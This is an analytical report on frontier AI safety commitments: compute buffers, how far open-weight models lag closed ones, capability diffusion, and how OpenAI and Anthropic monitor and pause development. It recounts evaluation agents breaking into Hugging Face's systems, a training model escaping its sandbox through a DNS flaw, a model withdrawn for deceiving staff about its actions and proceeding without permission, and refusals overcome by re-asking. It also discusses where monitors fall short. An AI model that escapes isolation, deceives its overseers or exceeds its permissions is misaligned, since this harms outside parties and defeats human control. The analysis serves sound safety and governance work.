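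By the same rule, a company's sixfold buffer in training compute is used up when $k^{0.7} = 6$, which means about 13 times as much inference compute per task. The research behind Ord's 0.7 gives a range of 0.5 to 1 for the exponent, so the factor could be between 6 and 36. AISI's increase from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens was a factor of 20.

Part of Ord's argument is reassuring. If dangerous ability requires a lot of inference, each use is expensive, so a developer can run fewer copies of a new model, and anyone who steals the weights still has to pay for the computers to run it. Society might be able to study the first very capable systems while they are too expensive for most people. Ord also noted that many methods of the time hit a plateau that extra compute could not get past, although companies were quickly finding ways around this.

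High running costs limit mass use much more than a single attack. Ord notes that someone could spend 100,000 times the normal amount on a few important tasks. An attacker needs only one success, and at AISI's prices even hundreds of attempts would cost a few thousand dollars.

Ord also considers what happens if companies use inference compute during training, by letting a model think for a long time, training a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeating the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and within 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody knew whether language models could improve as much. If they can, an ability that takes one model millions of tokens could take the next model far fewer, and the company would have it before the public knew. He therefore wants companies to disclose their current capabilities.

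### A model carried past its threshold

Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model with an 80 percent hacking horizon of 4 hours. Its new model reaches 2 hours, one doubling below the threshold, in a test that stops at 2.5 million tokens. The company releases the model with its existing safeguards.

Some weeks later, an outside programmer publishes a harness with good compaction that lets the model work productively through 50 million tokens. If its gain matches AISI's frontier trend, its horizon would rise to 14 hours, which would put it 1.8 doublings above the threshold without any retraining.

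It doesn't need the whole budget to get there. If the horizon grows as a power of the token budget $b$, AISI's two points give

$$h(b) = 2\ \text{hours} \times \left(\frac{b}{2.5\ \text{million}}\right)^{0.65}$$

and the horizon reaches 4 hours at about 7.3 million tokens. A user could cross the company's threshold by tripling the budget, for less than the price of lunch.

The company's buffer would also be too small. At 2.9 months per doubling, the ten months in the earlier example allow 3.4 doublings instead of 2.1. Adding the 2.8 doublings missed by testing on a small budget brings the buffer to 6.2, so for a 40-hour threshold the alarm would have to go off at about half an hour. If the company tested with 50 million tokens from the start, it would need a buffer of 3.4 doublings plus whatever still larger budgets or better tools might add. The 3.4 doublings alone would put the alarm at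 just under 4 hours.

### What a developer can do about it

That calculation makes stronger elicitation before release look worth the money. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing with the best enhancements available, and AISI now raises the budget, where it can, until the results stop improving. A large company can afford this. Five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's hacking suite would cost about $3,500 at the average of $10 per attempt, although newer models and longer tasks could cost much more.

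But a developer can only test with methods it knows about. It is also likely to test its own model alone, whereas Land's system got several of its answers from Claude Opus 4.5 after GPT-5.2 and Gemini had failed. A company's release tests would have covered that combination only if the company had built it using its rivals' models.

The developer therefore also needs a margin for gains nobody has found yet. Anthropic's policy used to allow for six months of accumulated improvements, but some companies allow for none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 10 percent on this point because it promised periodic reviews but had no safety margin or forecast. The right size for the margin is hard to know, and Davidson and colleagues left open whether the total gain has a ceiling. For hacking, one could start from the 2.8 doublings that AISI measured. A company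 that already tests with 50 million tokens has covered those doublings and would have to guess how much more to allow for.

Scheduled retesting replaces some of this guesswork with measurement, and it suits gains that build up slowly, such as better coding tools. It is less effective when a scaffold already exists before a new model is released, as Land's did. With a test every six months, people could have used the new model with his scaffold for almost half a year before anyone checked the combination. A developer could shorten this delay by retesting whenever an outside group reports an unusually high score, which takes little effort because the group has already done most of the work.

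A retest is useful only if the developer can act on it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, limit it to approved customers or cap the tokens available for risky work. Davidson and colleagues thought this kind of monitoring could reduce the need for exhaustive testing and large buffers. But a per-session cap does little to stop someone who starts many sessions, and when a scaffold uses models from three companies, each company sees only the requests sent to its own model.

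Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't see what people do with their copies, limit their compute budgets or take the model back. Retesting may still warn others, but the developer can no longer add safeguards. Elicitation and the margin still help because the developer applies them before publication, when it can still keep the weights private. If it plans to publish them, elicitation has to include fine-tuning, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model.

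Ord's point about running costs is somewhat reassuring for open-weight models, because whoever downloads the weights has to pay for the inference. AISI expects this protection to weaken as tokens get cheaper. The margin $G$ also has to be larger than for a model on the company's own servers, because it must cover every gain that anyone will ever find, not just those people could make before the next retest and the response to it.

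## Open-weight models and the spread of capabilities to weaker actors

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Other Chinese companies followed with open-weight models, and by mid-2026 the leading ones included DeepSeek's V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and Kimi K3 from Moonshot.

Open-weight models have weak safeguards, so a company can fully keep its safety commitment and still see an unprotected model with the same capabilities appear soon afterwards. How much the commitment helped depends on how long that took and what defenders did in the meantime.

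### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading model on its general index by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months. To measure the lag, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted the two models as level if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

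That test is lenient, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's central score to be the higher one. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag, since it averaged 8 points, which the leading models take about seven months to gain at 14 points a year. The rise in the lag from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling further behind, because the 90 percent interval for the recent gap (7 to 11 points) includes the earlier average of 7.

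Epoch warns that even its recent figure for the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on both and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though part of that difference may come from outside hosting companies running the open models badly. Developers of closed models also hold back some of their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

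AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the most detailed measurement for hacking. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and ten runs through The Last Ones, the simulated company network. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks five months after Opus 4.5's release, but did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and not a leading model for hacking.

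| Measurement | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| AISI, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed. That may be right, but the recent figure is based on two models, and V4-Pro's lag on the long attack was more than seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's hacking index in October 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

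All these figures measure how long ago closed models could do what open models can do now, so they don't predict when open models will reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this point with a different general index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

The lag also varies between advances. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, whereas R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. At AISI's rate, an open model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by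 a wide margin on cyber* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and CAISI but remained far behind the leading American models.

None of these measurements covers help with biological weapons. AISI says explicitly that its hacking results support no conclusions about other abilities.

### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how weaker developers can gain a capability without the leaders losing their advantage. Let $f_t(i)$ be the performance that a developer gets in year $t$ by spending $i$ dollars on training compute. Better algorithms and cheaper chips raise it every year:

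$$f_{t+1}(i) > f_t(i)$$

One consequence is the access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. In 2017, for example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard benchmark cost over $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. The other is the performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance each year. The developers with the largest budgets therefore keep reaching new abilities first, and smaller developers reach them later.

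The performance effect helps if-then commitments, because dangerous abilities will usually appear first at a few rich companies that outsiders can watch. The access effect undermines them, because a capability threshold is a fixed level of ability that more actors can reach over time. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first track large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

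Leading developers widen their advantage by raising their budgets and keeping their methods secret. They lose it on tasks where performance reaches a ceiling, because once a model can do everything the task requires, further progress adds nothing and followers can catch up. If they do, a company can't use a better model to protect people from a worse one, since neither has room left to improve at the task.

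### How long a capability stays expensive

Suppose training a model with some ability costs $K$ today, a weaker developer can spend $b$, and efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year. The developer can afford the ability after

$$t = \frac{\ln(K/b)}{\ln g}$$

years. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, so a group with $1 million would need a hundredfold fall in cost.

| Efficiency gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
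|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16x | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60x | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Estimates of $g$ for language models include about 3x, 6x, and a range of 16x to 60x. The lower estimates fit the older cases that Pilz and colleagues collected. The cost of the image classifier fell by nearly 4x a year. The company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3x a year. Both figures include gains in hardware price performance, which doubled roughly every two years.

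The estimates differ largely because they are based on different measures of progress. Measuring how much less compute a newer algorithm needs to predict text equally well gives a low figure. Using benchmark scores instead gives a higher one, because those scores also reflect better data and training aimed at the tested skills. The highest figures come from comparing a leading model with the cheapest later model that matches it, and they include whatever the later model gained from the leading one.

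The value of $g$ also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that small models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on a test of science questions, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. A single value of $g$ can therefore be badly wrong for a particular dangerous skill.

The higher estimates better match how quickly developers have recently caught up with the leaders. Epoch estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1. Its data also suggest that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took less than a tenth as much as GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the general index, and GPT-5 scored 150. At 3x a year, efficiency gains would take about two years to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. The compute figures for o1 and GPT-5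 are speculative, but they would have to be far off for a six-month lag to fit that rate.

### Help from the leader's own model

Chinese developers might keep up by finding better algorithms, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models, a practice loosely called distillation. Epoch AI doubts that better algorithms explain much, because the companies with the most compute can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and they produced most of the important advances.

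Copying methods helps more. A small academic team nearly reproduced DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But the follower still has to do its own experiments and then a training run that may take three months, and leaders can copy published methods too.

Distillation most clearly helps developers who are behind. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch notes that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. It guesses that distillation makes training several times more efficient, but not ten times. Distilled models may do worse at skills their developers didn't target, and strong reasoning still requires a lot of trial-and-error training.

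Limiting access to a dangerous model also makes it harder to copy, because followers can't distill it. If distillation makes training three times more efficient and other progress improves efficiency sixfold a year, losing access to distillation sets a follower back about seven months. If other progress is only threefold a year, the setback is a full year. This rough calculation suggests that Anthropic may have delayed open-weight equivalents of Mythos Preview by restricting the model to selected partners. The benefit lasts only until Anthropic or a rival sells general access to an equally capable model. Other developers also learned from the announcement of Mythos Preview that its capabilities are within reach, which may encourage them to put more effort into matching them.

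### What one company's promise buys

OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Four months later, GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, performed about as well on AISI's short tasks. GLM-5.2 may not meet OpenAI's definition of High, which also covers long operations against defended targets, and it did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on the simulated network. OpenAI's safeguards for High kept skills of this kind from the public for about four months as measured by the short tasks, and probably somewhat longer as measured by the simulated network.

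After that, an attacker who needs only those skills can use the open model instead of the guarded one, and it may be cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run through AISI's network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. If Epoch AI is right that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, high running costs are quickly becoming less of a barrier to attackers.

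The promise still protects people from whatever the leading company's newest model can do that open models can't. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. A lag of 4 to 7 months is 0.9 to 1.5 doublings, so the leading model can handle tasks roughly two to three times as long as open models can. Each promise delays a particular danger by months, which is worth having but much less than preventing it, and the company has to renew the protection with every new model.

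The spread of capabilities weakens some safety commitments more than others. A rival's open-weight model gives criminals another way to get help with an attack, so a company's refusal to help them is less valuable. But safeguards against a company's own model sabotaging the company's work or attacking outsiders during a test keep their full value, because the weaker models other people can download do nothing to reduce those risks.

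### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

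Anthropic used to have a similar clause. Since its rewrite of February 2026, it has instead listed the situations in which it promises to act because of what rivals are doing. Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has three:

| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
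| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| Strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The case for such clauses is strongest when stopping would achieve little. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, keeping one with safeguards off the market deprives honest users of it and does almost nothing to stop the criminal. Conditional promises can also encourage cooperation, since a company can agree to be careful without being the only careful one. Anthropic hopes they will help avoid an accidental "race to the bottom", provided other companies also demonstrate their safety work.

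The objection to making safety promises depend on competitors is that this releases a company from its promise in the situation it is most likely to face. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if a competitor is a few months behind and has poor safeguards. Appendix A doesn't specify how many months make a "significant" lead. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, a term that Anthropic ties to its threshold for automated AI research, so a model that is dangerous only because it is good at hacking would not trigger a delay, however far ahead Anthropic was. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

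An honest policy can still require very little, so Williams and Freund don't answer the charge by preferring honesty to an unreliable pledge.

OpenAI's clause is stricter as written, but open-weight models make it easy to meet the condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so almost any protection on a closed model is stronger. The main constraint is therefore that the adjustment must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI judges that itself.

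A narrower clause would answer much of the criticism. A company could promise to relax its safeguards only for abilities that tests have already found in a widely available model, and to keep them for all others. Safeguards would then depend on what attackers can already get, and the company could not relax them just because a rival might soon release something dangerous.

### Time for defenders

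Toner calls the period between the first clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and she proposes that society use it to prepare for what criminals will soon be able to do. This differs from a developer's safety buffer, which gives a company time to protect its own model. Before hacking abilities spread, governments could help power and water companies improve their security and plan for recovery from major attacks. To prepare for biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring.

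To lengthen the buffer, she proposes that developers delay the release of open-weight equivalents and that researchers forecast dangerous abilities earlier. She opposes trying to stop the spread indefinitely, which she thinks would require ever more intrusive surveillance and still fail. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* likewise calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do. That framing seems better, because adaptation takes time, which limits can provide.

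Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances fast enough to bring several new threats within a few years. She also worries that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. AISI measured a gain of 2.8 doublings from larger token budgets, equal to about 13 months of progress at the usual rate. A comparable gain for an open model could eliminate the buffer.

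Companies gave some defenders a head start with Mythos Preview and Astra. The surge in reported flaws after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview is the best evidence that defenders used the time, though the reported flaws have not necessarily been repaired. OpenAI gave its first few vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber two months after it began releasing Astra, and other approved defenders waited longer. If open models follow Astra after four to seven months, most defenders will have lost a quarter to half of the available time before they could use such a model.

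Publishing a security fix can help attackers, because the fix often reveals the flaw and software remains exposed until people install the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Defenders who find thousands of flaws may therefore make things worse for a while if they publish fixes faster than they can deliver them to users.

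Open models also help some defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

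Both are probably right about different defenders. A technology company with its own engineers can use a new tool the same day. A hospital has to buy the tool, test it and avoid interrupting patient care, so four to seven months may not be enough. Defending against biological threats is likely to be harder still. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker model.

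Pilz and colleagues want governments to arrange for the leading developers to share what they find, because protection depends on how much time defenders have between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread. A company could do this by telling governments and major software makers as soon as a model passes its alert threshold. In the earlier example of six-month checkpoints, that warning comes at least three months before a model becomes dangerous. If open models then take four to seven months to catch up, defenders have at least seven to ten months instead of four to seven.

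## The Hugging Face incident: triggers placed at release and checks during development

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI says that Astra, which it later rated Critical, was not one of these models. The harm occurred during testing, so a check just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

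### What OpenAI's framework required before release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required strong security during development for a model rated High in hacking ability. The other safeguards were due only before release or large-scale internal use, so an evaluation did not trigger them. Models that had reached Critical, or that OpenAI forecast would reach it, needed extra safeguards throughout development, but in July OpenAI had not announced any such model.

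The framework also called for evaluating a model before choosing its safeguards. For the tests, OpenAI tells staff to use the strongest settings, the best scaffolds they have and a version of the model that almost never refuses. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but it means the company runs the model in its most dangerous form before deciding what protection it needs.

OpenAI had anticipated part of this danger. It warned in its framework that a model with High hacking ability, if it could also work for long periods without direction, might get past monitoring and sandboxes (closed environments meant to isolate it). OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. But it treated long-range autonomy as a research subject and set no threshold for it. OpenAI also wrote the framework to prevent much larger harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds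 of billions of dollars in damage. It could therefore have followed the framework fully and still had the July incident.

OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. It had focused on internal deployments of the company's leading models and on large reinforcement learning runs, which OpenAI considered the riskiest work. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored every training run or other workload in which models used tools. A hacking evaluation falls into neither group that OpenAI had focused on, although it gives a model tools and a reason to attack something.

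OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for American and European law, similarly focuses on models released to outsiders and covers internal ones only "in some cases".

OpenAI had meanwhile found with another model that tests before deployment can miss bad behaviour. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after staff saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. It then built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions before restoring limited access.

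### How the checks moved earlier

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, while staff tested models and safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI also cited the early evidence about Astra as a reason for slowing down, so the incident doesn't account for the whole delay.

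On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and contacted an outside chatbot. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Two months of work on isolation had failed to keep the model off the internet, but OpenAI told The Insider that a monitor, a second model that watches the one in training, had detected the September event.

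Eight days after that event, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the September pause. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI stopped the release because of the model's behavior, and no capability threshold was involved.

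In the same week, OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases in training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied these structured arguments to development, including training and fine-tuning. OpenAI's version covers only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of its contents:

- Developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks a run.
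- They should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter afterwards.
- They should attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model saved during the run, to find gaps before a later version does.
- A live monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically.

Mowshowitz wasn't sure this would be enough, but thought that a developer who did all of it would be far ahead of current practice.

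OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration in September, and by 9 November it required them for some work. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job involving agents now needs an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room gives each job an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. On 18 November OpenAI described the safety reviews a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release.

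In July, the framework did not firmly require safeguards against a High model's own misbehaviour until large-scale internal deployment. By November, a researcher needed an approved safety case before an agent could produce any output in a research job. That is a large change in four months, although OpenAI still approves its own cases.

### Checkpoints, stage gates and continuous monitoring

METR found that developers' policies typically scheduled evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, so tests during training were not new in 2026. OpenAI added what engineers call a stage gate, a review that controls whether a model may move into a setting where it has more access. This review happens only when someone wants to move the model, whereas a checkpoint happens on schedule, even if nothing about the model's use is about to change. Continuous monitoring examines what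 the model does while it is working.

| Method | What it examines | How long a problem can go unnoticed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Mostly what the model can do | Months, if tests are six months apart | Staff time and test runs |
| Stage gate | The model and the safeguards for its next setting | Weeks, while the model stays in one stage | Delay before each move |
| Continuous monitoring | What the model is doing | Minutes, if the monitor recognises the problem | About 20% more computation for the work monitored |

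The delays are rough estimates, since a training run can last longer than a few weeks and a careful company can test more often than twice a year. OpenAI's published monitoring target is to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing a concern. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and Control Room takes up to 35 seconds to cut off the model's output. The total is about an hour from the concern surfacing to the cutoff.

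OpenAI's estimate of a 20 percent overhead applies to the inference being monitored, and the figure varies a lot between workloads. On a fixed number of computers, that overhead would reduce the monitored work by a sixth, or roughly two months' worth each year. The two pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, a total of 25 days. Monitoring might therefore take up more computing time than an occasional pause, but a company that relies on pauses alone still needs a way to know when to pause.

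Stage gates also reduce the safety buffer a developer needs. In the earlier example, the buffer was ten months, or 2.1 doublings at AISI's rate for hacking. If a gate meant that no model went more than six weeks without a test, the buffer would fall to 1.1 doublings. Earlier checks don't speed up the building, so even if a test could start the moment a model became dangerous, the developer would still need 0.9 of a doubling to cover one month of testing and three months of building.

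### What monitoring can miss

The best argument for continuous checks is that they cover the period in which the July and September events happened. A company can't schedule a test for the moment an agent finds a way out of its sandbox, and it has little idea beforehand which of thousands of research jobs will produce the attempt. If it monitors all of them continuously, it doesn't have to predict either.

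But monitoring detects only what a model does, so it can miss a dangerous ability the model hasn't used. Suppose a company trains a model on programming tasks, and the model also becomes good enough at biology to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Nobody asks it about pathogens during training, so the monitor has nothing to report. The company finds out only if it runs a biology test. Monitoring therefore doesn't shorten the blind interval for this danger and can't replace the checkpoint.

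The division is less sharp for hacking, because an agent that breaks out of a sandbox shows that it has the skill, so monitoring can reveal a capability that the tests underestimated. But monitoring detects the attempt only once it is under way, and perhaps after it has succeeded. In September the model had already contacted the chatbot. An hour from alert to shutdown is short compared with the 12 hours Astra needed to break an operating system's protections, but a single request to an outside service takes seconds.

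OpenAI's monitors also examine the models' written reasoning where available, and Astra's was already harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company now tests during training how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour, which gives it some notice if monitoring stops working. It has also stopped relying on any single barrier. OpenAI says it depends most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about whether the model behaves as intended. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape the research environment, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

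This is a sensible way to test a sandbox, but it has the same timing problem as any other test. If the attacking models are a month older than the model in training, hacking ability has grown by about a fifth of a doubling since then at AISI's rate, and a jump between models could make the difference much larger. The September detection is encouraging, but it is a single success reported by OpenAI itself, and nobody can know how many attempts the monitors missed.

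### What should follow an alarm

OpenAI has a clear rule for the first hour, when staff are expected to pause unless they can show that a serious alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Anthropic's old policy did when test results were uncertain.

The rule becomes burdensome if false alarms are common. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly raises its highest alert in one of every 10,000. Staff would get ten false alarms a day, or about 300 for each real breach if breaches happen once a month. They would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive or to dismiss its alerts too quickly. OpenAI wants its monitors to miss very little, which usually means accepting more false alarms. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no figures on false alerts or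 on how often it has used Control Room to stop a job.

No such rule covers the larger decisions: whether the company must also stop its other runs after an alert about one, and what evidence would let it start again. An if-then commitment is supposed to settle these questions in advance, but in August and September OpenAI worked them out as it went along. It deserves credit for stopping much more than the affected runs, but a company under greater commercial pressure could respond to the same alarm by fixing one configuration error and resuming that afternoon.

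Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a safety rule required a pause or the company chose it. Anthropic delayed pretraining new leading models by six weeks, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company said it made the decision independently of any security incidents.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's written policy deals with internal models mainly by requiring the company to publish, within 30 days, an analysis of any that pose significantly greater risks. The rule covers risks from automated research and from serious misalignment, in which a model might sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting.

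It would have done little in a case like the one in July. A model that is only undergoing tests may not count as internally deployed, and hacking skill alone is not one of the listed risks, although a model that breaks out of its test might count as misaligned. Anthropic can also keep using the model while it writes the analysis. In 30 days, the time horizon grows by a fifth of a doubling at AISI's rate for hacking, or by a third of a doubling at METR's fastest rate. The delay could be much longer than 30 days, because the period begins only when Anthropic reaches its conclusion.

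Anthropic has narrowed its discretion in one respect by requiring its regular Risk Reports to cover any internal model it is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In these reports, it must also review its decisions to use such models internally between reports and state whether they still seem reasonable. Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. That would be a form of continuous monitoring, but the policy links it to the threshold for automated research, and the roadmap goals are not binding.

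OpenAI's new checks are much better suited to stopping an agent mid-attack. Anthropic's rule gives outsiders documents to read, which matters when the developer approves its own safety cases and decides when to end its own pauses. OpenAI could combine the two with little extra work by promising to publish, within 30 days of any serious alarm, what its monitors found, what it stopped and why it considered it safe to resume.

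## Thresholds on the rate of progress: automated AI research

The calculations so far take the pace of progress as given, but AI that does AI research can change that pace. If such models double the speed of AI progress, all other dangerous abilities arrive in half the time, and a buffer that would have given ten months' notice gives five.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic names several fields where automated research could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now it tests only for automated AI research, partly because faster AI research could by itself make all the other threats develop very quickly.

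### What a faster pace does to other buffers

Let $r$ be the pace of progress relative to normal. The doubling time falls from $D$ to $D/r$, and the buffer inequality becomes

$$B \geq \frac{r\,(C + T + L)}{D} + G$$

The table below uses the ten months from the earlier example, a normal doubling time of four months and a capability threshold of 40 hours. It leaves out gains after release.

| Pace of progress | Buffer needed | Alarm level |
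|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.5 doublings | about 7 hours |
| 1.5 times normal | 3.75 doublings | about 3 hours |
| 2 times normal | 5 doublings | 75 minutes |
| 3 times normal | 7.5 doublings | about 13 minutes |

These figures assume that safeguards take as long to build as before, but AI may speed up that work too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build a system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It finished on 6 October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The buffer would not need to grow if all safety work sped up as much as model progress, but that seems unlikely because AI can do little to shorten a laboratory trial with human novices.

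Races between companies could also become harder to restrain. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) points out that a company today has to wait for new chips or raise money to buy more, and that its rivals can roughly observe how much computing power it has. If AI found better algorithms that allowed rapid progress on existing chips, those delays would matter less, and no company could be sure that a rival wasn't secretly pulling ahead.

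### Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two cases. One is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has to satisfy all of these conditions:

| Condition in version 3.4 | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress | A forecast can be enough |
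| The progress must be in "aggregate capabilities" | A leap in one skill doesn't count |
| The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate it has seen without it | A speed-up with other causes raises the bar; "extended" means at least three model generations, so one lucky jump doesn't |
| Automation must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling | Anthropic doesn't have to prove the cause |
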